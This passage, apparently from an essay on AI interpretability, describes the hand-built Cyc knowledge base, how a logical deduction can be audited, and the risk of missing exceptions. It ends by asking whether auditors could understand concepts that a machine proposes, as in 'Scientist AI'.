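While NET-VISA covers one subject, Cyc was meant to cover the everyday knowledge that people rarely state. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984. Its builders wrote assertions by hand in a logical language, and the collection grew to tens of millions.

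When a program reaches a conclusion by logical deduction, it can list the assertions it used, and the conclusion follows from those alone. An auditor can therefore trace a single answer from a very large explicit model without reading the whole model, although a long deduction may still take a long time to check.

Information that nobody has written down is the harder problem, as with the corroded valve in the chemical plant. If a system contains the assertions "birds can normally fly" and "a penguin is a bird", but no exception for penguins, it will conclude that penguins can fly, and every step of the deduction will look sound.

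Cyc never approached the range of today's language models. Critics argue that people know too much, with too many exceptions, for anyone to write it all down. Lenat believed that a program needs a large stock of common sense before it can learn the rest by reading, so the slow manual work had to come first.

Scientist AI would remove the need for that work by having a machine propose the statements. But people chose the terms in Cyc, the variables in the pneumonia data and the physical quantities in NET-VISA, so inspecting these models doesn't test whether auditors could understand concepts introduced by a machine.
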